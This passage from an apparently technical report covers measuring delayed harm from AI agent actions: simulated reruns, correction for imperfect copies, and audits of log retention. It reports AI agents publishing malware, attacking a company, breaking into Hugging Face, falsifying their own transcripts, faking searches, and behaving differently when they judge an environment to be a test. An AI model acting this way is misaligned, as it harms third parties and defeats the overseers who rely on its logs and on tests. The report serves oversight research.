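The driverless miles offered only a weak check. With an operator on board, there were 46 actual and simulated contacts, or about 7.5 per million miles. At that rate, the expected number in the 65,000 driverless miles is 0.5, or 0.2 if only the 19 actual contacts are counted. The single contact that occurred is compatible with both figures. Waymo also extended the driverless period to the end of September 2020 to include that contact. Because the end of follow-up depended on the outcome, the driverless rate is biased upward.

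Waymo has since driven many millions of miles without anyone behind the wheel, so mileage is no longer the obstacle. A fair check must count the same minor contacts, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, on similar roads and with similar software. Police reports are not enough because they omit many of these contacts. Even a fair check would test only the average rate, since nobody can find out what would have happened in a particular case had the driver not taken over.

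Simulating what would have happened is harder for AI agents than for Waymo's cars. Waymo had to predict a few seconds of braking and steering, while a developer estimating harm by day 180 has to predict months of decisions by customers, colleagues and attackers. According to the study, modelling people's behaviour over long periods is difficult.

### Repeated runs

An agent may behave differently each time it continues from the same saved state. Wu and colleagues restored a randomly chosen state from each task run and repeated the rest of the run three times. In 67.7% of 1,735 task runs, at least one repeat differed in a way that could change the outcome. Vague instructions made this more likely, for example when nothing specified whether to inspect, change or test a file first.

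A single run can therefore be misleading. Anthropic's internal research model broke off an attack on a real company, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed away only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the model's original decision to stop may have been luck.

When an action is run several times, the developer should record the share of runs that end in harm. Counting an action as harmful if any run ends in harm would inflate the rate. If every flagged action had a 10% chance of causing harm, running each one five times would count about 41% of them as harmful. One run per session is usually enough to estimate an average over thousands of sessions, because chance variation largely cancels out. Repeated runs matter most when there are few sessions or when somebody wants to judge a particular one.

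### How closely simulated responses match real ones

The easiest way to simulate a remote service is to return made-up answers in the right format. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this approach for testing customer-service agents before release. A hundred conversations take less than ten minutes, and the tests revealed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But the method doesn't test what happens in the systems behind the tools. If an agent cancels an order in such a copy and then looks it up, the order may still appear active.

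A program that keeps track of changes avoids this. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) sent valid and deliberately faulty requests to real services, including the workplace platform Lark, and saved the responses. A language model then wrote programs that imitate the tools, including their error messages, and record what the agent creates, changes or deletes.

A language model can also write the responses itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used its coding agent. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. A basic simulator fooled it 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost as good as a coin toss, when the simulator also had:

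- the tool results from the original session
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

Shadow execution would probably do somewhat worse, because the original session contains no tool results from after the reversal. Read-only access is also risky when the action is suspicious, because an agent can leak a password by putting it in the address of a web page it requests. A simulated response can also look real but be wrong. For example, if the simulator invents a backup that the customer never had, the copy will not show a permanent loss of data.

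Errors may also build up during a long run. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated environments, cites earlier research in which language models predicted a program's results less accurately as the number of connected changes grew. The simulation is likely to be least reliable at the end of a run, which is when delayed harm occurs.

Comparing harm rates is more informative than comparing appearances. Williams and colleagues did this for misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They took the beginnings of real conversations with GPT-5.4, had the same model write the next response again in the test environment, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the original and new responses. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference beyond chance had to come from the environment.

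Differences between the copied and real environments affected the forecasts more than changes in what users asked. The largest error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. They suspect the cause was a difference in how the test system generated responses, which OpenAI has since corrected. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

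A developer can do the same with sessions that nobody reverted, by rerunning them in copies and comparing the results with what happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a similar paired design, in which four models carry out the same 80 tasks with both simulated and real tools. The tools are web search, a calculator, a restricted Python interpreter and access to approved files, so an agent could do little damage with any of them.

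### Agents that recognise the copy

An agent that notices it is in a copy may act differently. Anthropic simulated the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malware and read the model's reasoning. In 76% of the runs with severely harmful actions, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. An obvious copy could therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it is. It could also make the estimate of harm too low, if the agent suspects a test and behaves unusually well.

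A model's comments about its surroundings are a poor guide to how those surroundings affect its behavior. When Anthropic added evidence at one point in the original transcript that the internet connection was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the malware by its original route.

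Tests that start from a real session are harder to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For conversations continued from real ones, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. Shadow execution has the same advantage because everything before the action really happened, but fake credentials and missing services could still reveal that the environment is a copy.

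### Correcting for an imperfect copy

If the developer knows how often the copy is wrong, the overall rate can still be right. Let $p$ be the true share of reverted actions that would have caused harm, $s$ the share of true harms that the copy catches, and $f$ the share of harmless actions in which it wrongly reports harm. The share of positive results, $q$, is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests:

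$$\hat p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the developer reverts all 5,000 flagged actions in the invented example, and the copy detects 80% of true harms and gives a false positive in 2% of harmless cases. It detects 400 of the 500 harms and adds 90 false positives, for a total of 490 positives, or 9.8% of the actions. The correction gives (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 10%, the true rate.

The uncorrected 9.8% is close to the truth only because the missed and false harms nearly cancel out. At other rates they don't:

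| True harm rate (invented example) | Positive results in copies | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 20% |

If a new model doubled the true rate from 10% to 20%, the uncorrected results would show an 80% increase instead of 100%. Estimates of low rates are also very sensitive to an error in $f$. If the copy wrongly shows harm in 3% of harmless cases while the developer believes the figure is 2%, a true rate of 10% is estimated as 11.2%, but a true rate of 1% is estimated as 2.3%.

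The developer has to estimate both error rates from actions that really ran, because only their real outcomes are known. Sessions randomly exempted from reversion are the best source. The developer also runs the actions from these sessions in isolated copies, and the people who score the copies must not know the real outcomes. Comparing the scores with the real outcomes also accounts for flaws that testers can exploit but attackers never do, because these count as false reports of harm. The developer must use the same number of runs and the same scoring rule for exempted and reverted actions.

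The 250 exempted sessions from the earlier example would include about 25 harms, which is few for estimating $s$. With error rates from this sample, the corrected estimate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 from the exempted sessions alone. Thousands of shadow runs therefore improve the estimate only a little.

Random exemption ensures that the exempted and reverted actions are equally risky, which allows a different calculation that makes better use of the same data. Among the 250 exempted sessions, the copy would on average miss five harms and report 4.5 false ones, so it undercounts harms by 0.5 in 250, or 0.2 percentage points. Adding this to 9.8% again gives 10%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. This calculation is less suitable for a group with a different harm rate, because the balance between missed and false harms changes with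 the rate.

The method is still least reliable for severe actions. The developer reverts all of them, so the error rates come from milder actions and may not apply. A severe action is more likely to involve payments, customers or other outsiders that the copy can only imitate, and an agent may be quicker to decide that a dramatic situation is fake. In the earlier example, 1,000 severe actions would cause 300 harms. If the copy detects only half of these and still wrongly reports harm in 2% of harmless cases, it gives 164 positives. Correcting that count with the 80% detection rate from milder actions gives an estimate of about 185 harms, which is 115 too low, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

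A developer can get some evidence of whether a copy reproduces technical damage by building a real system with nothing valuable in it, such as a working database of invented customers. The developer can let a severe action run in both that system and a copy of it, then compare the damage. This comparison can't measure customers' reactions or losses, because the system has no real customers.

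## Auditing the retention rule

All the designs so far depend on the system keeping and deleting logs exactly as the rule says. A written policy is not evidence that it does. A deletion script may still use last year's 30-day setting, or an engineer may save a few interesting logs by hand and delete some embarrassing ones. When a disk fills up, the operator may delete the largest files first. In all these cases, the written policy stays the same and the harm curve looks normal.

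Anthropic has reported similar gaps between policy and practice in its training. The company tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide it. But Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so by accident. Its monitors also flagged some faulty training environments that human reviewers wrongly dismissed as false alarms. Log deletion depends on the same kind of configuration and judgement, so an auditor has to compare what happened to the logs with what the retention rule required.

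### Survival of flagged and unflagged logs

The auditor can apply the Kaplan-Meier formula separately to flagged and unflagged sessions, with early deletion as the event instead of harm. This gives the share of each group's logs still on file on each day. If every log has a 180-day retention period, both shares should stay at 100% until day 180, apart from deletions by users.

Suppose 3% of the 5,000 flagged logs in the invented example disappear early, compared with 1% of the 95,000 unflagged ones. The difference is about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Flagged sessions may be longer, and the operator may have deleted the largest files. A sudden drop in the retention curve on day 30 suggests that an old deletion job is still running, while a slow decline suggests that people are deleting logs by hand.

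With this many sessions, the test also detects differences too small to matter. If all those logs had disappeared on day 30, at random within each group, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of harm by day 180 would be 0.68% instead of 0.69%. If 40% of the flagged logs and no others had disappeared that day, the estimate would be 0.58%. The auditor should therefore report the effect on the harm estimate as well as the test result.

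Late flags can distort the comparison. A reviewer can flag a session on day 60 after reading its log only if the log still exists. If the auditor counts that session as flagged from the start, flagged logs will seem to last longer than they do. The session should count as unflagged until day 60 and as flagged afterwards.

The auditor can repeat the comparison by model version, customer type or session length, but can detect only differences related to something in the records. Suppose an employee somehow recognised the 114 unflagged sessions that would cause harm after day 30 and deleted their logs. The unflagged curve would fall by only 0.12 percentage points, but the harm estimate would fall from 0.69% to 0.58%.

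### The size and make-up of the random sample

If the developer keeps a random 2% of the 95,000 unflagged logs for longer, the draw should select about 1,900, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{95{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.98}\approx 43$$

A count of 1,700 is 4.6 standard deviations too low. Chance would produce such a large error only a few times in a million, so the auditor should look for a fault.

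Companies that run online experiments use the same check and call a failure a *sample ratio mismatch*. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes such mismatches as common in large-scale experiments and lists causes such as users put in the wrong group, data lost on the way from the user's device, and errors in later processing. A processing error can be especially harmful if it removes one kind of case more than others, a risk that *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out. With agent logs, a cleaning script might discard every log without a proper ending, including those of agents that crashed the system they were working on.

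Counting the logs twice helps to locate the fault. On day 29, just after the draw, the auditor compares the count with the expected 1,900, allowing for chance. The list of selected sessions must not change after that. On day 180, the auditor should find either a log or a user's deletion request for every session on the list. Even one log missing without such a request is a fault, so no statistical test is needed.

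The sample can have the right total even if somebody has tampered with it. If an employee swaps 100 selected sessions for 100 from the riskiest tenth, the total is still 1,900, but that tenth now supplies about 290 sessions. Random selection would supply about 190, with a standard deviation of only 13. The auditor should therefore compare the make-up of the sample with that of all unflagged sessions.

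*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how eBay automated both checks. Its platform runs hundreds of experiments on any given day. One process tests whether the assignment was random, and another monitors group sizes.

The usual chi-squared test keeps its stated false alarm rate only if the auditor uses it once. A developer who tested each month's draw at the 5% level would get at least one false alarm in 46% of years, even with a perfect system. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* provides a sequential test that allows for repeated checks of a growing count.

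Small faults in the draw remain hard to find. If the system fails to select 50 sessions it should have selected, the count is only a little more than one standard deviation below its expected value.

### Committing to the random seed

A sample can have the right size and make-up even if somebody rigged the draw. About one in ten 2% draws contains none of the 114 unflagged sessions that cause later harm. An employee who knew which sessions these were could try random seeds until a draw left them all out, which would take about ten attempts. The resulting sample could easily pass the tests above.

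To prevent this, the developer can commit to the seed in advance. Before the month's sessions start, it chooses a long random seed and gives the auditor the seed's fingerprint, or hash. The auditor can't work out the seed from the fingerprint, and the developer can't find a different seed with the same fingerprint. On day 29 the system calculates a number between 0 and 1 for each unflagged session $i$:

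$$u_i=\frac{H(\text{seed},\,i)}{2^{256}}$$

Here $H$ is a hash function that turns the seed and the session number into a whole number below $2^{256}$. The system selects every session with $u_i<0.02$. The developer then reveals the seed, and the auditor repeats the calculation, which should give the same list.

This works only if nobody can choose the session numbers. Otherwise, an employee who knew the seed could give a dangerous session a number that the draw would not select. The auditor can prevent this by contributing a second random number on day 29, after receiving a fingerprint of the full session list. The draw then uses both the seed and the auditor's number, so neither the developer nor the auditor controls the result alone. Staff also can't know in advance which sessions the developer will follow for longer, so they can't give those sessions special care.

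The commitment protects only the selection. Someone could still delete a selected log on day 50 or leave a session off the list before the draw.

### Planted test records

The auditor can also run sessions of its own, note their numbers and ask for the logs later. If the system loses 1% of the records it should keep, the chance that 300 planted records all survive is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

If an auditor plants 300 records and all of them are still there, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the system loses less than about 1% of records. Ruling out a loss rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted records.

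The calculation assumes that the system loses records independently. If a failed disk can destroy a whole day's logs, 300 records planted on the same day will probably all survive or all disappear. The auditor should therefore spread them over different days, servers and products. Some should contain harmless text that triggers a flag, to test whether flags affect retention. Others should be due for deletion on day 30, so that the auditor can confirm that they are gone and that the privacy promise to users is being kept.

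Planted records work best when every log has the same retention period. If the developer keeps only 2% of unflagged logs, the auditor has to plant 15,000 sessions for about 300 to be selected. Checking the 1,900 real logs that the draw selected is much easier.

The auditor can check that those logs still exist without reading them. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) presents a way for customers to check that a server they don't trust still has their files. The customer keeps a small, fixed amount of data about the files and challenges the server to prove that it still has randomly chosen blocks of them. The server's answers are short, and the customer never has to download the files. An auditor could use this method to check logs full of private text. It can miss damage to a very small part of a file, and it can't detect that a log was incomplete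 when the server first stored it.

Planted records can reveal faulty software and full disks, but not an employee who removes embarrassing sessions, because the planted records cause no harm and nobody has a reason to delete them. They should look like ordinary customers' sessions, because a system may handle test accounts differently. The analyst leaves the planted records out of the harm rate.

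### Completeness of the session list

The survival curves and the random draw both start from the developer's own list of sessions. If a session is missing from that list, nobody can draw it or notice that its log is gone. The auditor therefore needs a second list from a different system. Billing records cover paying customers. For free use, internal work and evaluations, the auditor can use compute records, which show when each machine ran which model.

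Suppose the log system lists 100,000 sessions with 690 harms, but the billing records contain 104,000 sessions. If the missing 4,000 are as risky as the rest, the true rate is still 0.69%. If they are as risky as flagged sessions, they add 400 harms and the true rate is 1.05%. The auditor should match the two sets of records session by session, because a duplicate entry can offset a missing one in the totals.

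Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations had a gap of this kind and missed the January incident. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. If it had checked the search against a full list of evaluation runs from its compute records, it would probably have found the missing transcripts in July, rather than in August while assembling files for METR.

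When METR investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, it directly measured how complete the agents' transcripts were. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, which gave the investigators a separate record to check the transcripts against. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they took 100 random messages and tried to find where in the transcripts an agent had written each one.

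| Transcripts available to METR | How OpenAI had selected them | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| About 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | About 30% |
| About 1,300 | The same, plus a search for the message board's name | A little over 90% |

In the larger set, the investigators found the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages (95% interval roughly 86% to 97%). For six more, they identified the agent but not the action. The set therefore included nearly all the agents involved, but many of their transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and others lost material when the agent's computing environment reset.

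Some logs may be incomplete even if every session is listed. To find incomplete logs, the auditor can compare the amount of text in each log with the amount the model processed according to the compute records. This comparison can't find sessions that are missing from both sources, for example because one fault affected both. Sessions that customers buy through a cloud provider may appear only in the provider's bills, so the auditor would need those too.

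### A record of deletions, holds and rule changes

When the system deletes a log, applies an incident hold or changes the retention period, it should record the time, the sessions affected, the reason and who or what made the change. To reveal later tampering, it can link the entries in a chain. The fingerprint $h_k$ of each new entry $e_k$ also depends on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_k=H(h_{k-1},\,e_k)$$

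If someone alters or removes an old entry, every later fingerprint changes. The developer sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor each day, so it can't rewrite older entries without the auditor finding out. This makes the record *tamper-evident*. The entries should contain random session numbers and no content. Otherwise the developer couldn't erase a user's data without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

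The tamper-proof log that Anthropic describes covers only reviewers' access to retained conversations. The company mentions no similar record of deletions, holds or rule changes, which an auditor of the harm rate needs more than the access log.

The chain doesn't help if someone deletes a log without creating an entry. The auditor can find such deletions with simple bookkeeping:

$$\text{sessions listed}=\text{logs on file}+\text{recorded deletions}$$

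If the list has 100,000 sessions, the archive holds 97,500 logs and the record shows 2,000 deletions, 500 logs have disappeared without explanation.

A log can also be false from the start. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified parts of some of their own transcripts. Fingerprints would preserve the false parts of such a log along with the rest. The logging system should therefore run where the agent can't reach it, and the auditor should compare a sample of logs with records from other systems, such as the customer's server.

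### Who can carry out the checks

A developer's own staff can run most of the checks every day. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, is a useful model for dividing this work. Under the code, the person who monitors risk management must not also be in charge of research or product development, and an internal audit function or its equivalent supports whoever is responsible for assurance. Similarly, the team whose product causes the harm shouldn't control the deletion job or the random seed. But internal auditors still work for a company that benefits from a low harm rate.

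Outside evaluators are more independent, but they depend on the developer for access. In the Hugging Face investigation, three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. On 3 August, METR let OpenAI choose between supplying broader data and continuing with the data METR already had. OpenAI chose to continue because assembling the full data would have taken much longer, but it supplied most of the missing data later that month. METR also admits it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions about the text.

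METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Employees may share confidential information with METR, and METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which an auditor needs for the denominator of a harm rate. But both investigations began after an incident. An auditor of the retention rule has to start months earlier, to receive the seed's fingerprint and plant test records.

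Auditors also need to check their own tools. METR had AI agents do most of its analysis because the transcripts were too long to read. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early graph, and nobody noticed for some time. An auditor who uses AI to trace sessions should include some cases with known answers.

Customers who hold their own logs can compare them with their bills and plant test sessions, though only for their own use of the agent. They can also check how long their storage keeps the logs, since *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic's 30-day requirement will continue to apply. The September 2026 article also says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its new system for scanning such data.

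### What audit laws require about records

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of frontier AI developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. New York lawmakers removed an audit requirement from the final version of their RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's law doesn't require audits either, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

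| Law or code | Independent audit | Records the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Every year from 2028 | Full audit report for as long as a model is in use plus 5 years; information removed from published documents for 5 years |
| New York | Not required | Information removed from published documents for 5 years |
| EU code | Optional | Incident documents for at least 5 years; descriptions of models, evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after a model's release |

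The New York period comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

None of the record-keeping duties in the table requires a developer to keep ordinary session logs for a fixed time. The EU code requires detailed incident documents, including the chain of events and the inputs and outputs involved. A developer could keep these for five years and delete the logs of harmless sessions after a day. The flag-based rule that gave an estimate of 6.5% instead of 0.69% would also satisfy the duties in the table.

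In their work on incident investigation, Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer when an investigation needs them. They also suggest longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as handling purchases. This is sensible for finding causes, but an analyst estimating delayed harm would then need a common analysis date for all sessions, or weights based on known inclusion probabilities.

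The Illinois audit could still cover the retention rule if the developer put the rule and the checks into its published safety framework, because the audit examines whether the developer follows that framework. The act doesn't require this, and the framework has to deal only with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of one company's customer database would normally be far below that threshold.

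The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying or removing materials. If the auditor can't keep the fingerprints of the seed and the deletion record, it can't later prove that somebody changed the seed or the record. The developer could solve this by publishing the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the sessions.

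Illinois officials may see less than the auditor because they receive the report after the developer has removed trade secrets and security details. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. A draft federal bill would go further by having licensed organisations audit large developers under government oversight, and Virginia is studying a similar system.

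### Deletions outside the rule

A perfect audit can show that the developer followed its rule, but not that deletions outside the rule were unrelated to risk. Suppose users delete 5,000 of the invented sessions on day 30, all harm-free so far, in the same proportion from the flagged and unflagged groups. The system records each request correctly, and every check gives the right result. If these sessions have average risk, about 21 of them will cause harm by day 180, and the estimate of 0.69% is sound. But if users tended to delete sessions in which the agent had made mistakes, the deleted sessions might account for 150 of the 414 later harms. The estimate would then be 0.55%, and the audit results would be the same.

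The developer could ask users why they deleted a session, but users don't have to answer, and those with something to hide are probably the least likely to. Technical faults can cause the same problem. If an agent's session overloads a server and crashes it, the crash may destroy the log of that session. The auditor can count the missing log but can't tell from the count whether the session later caused harm.
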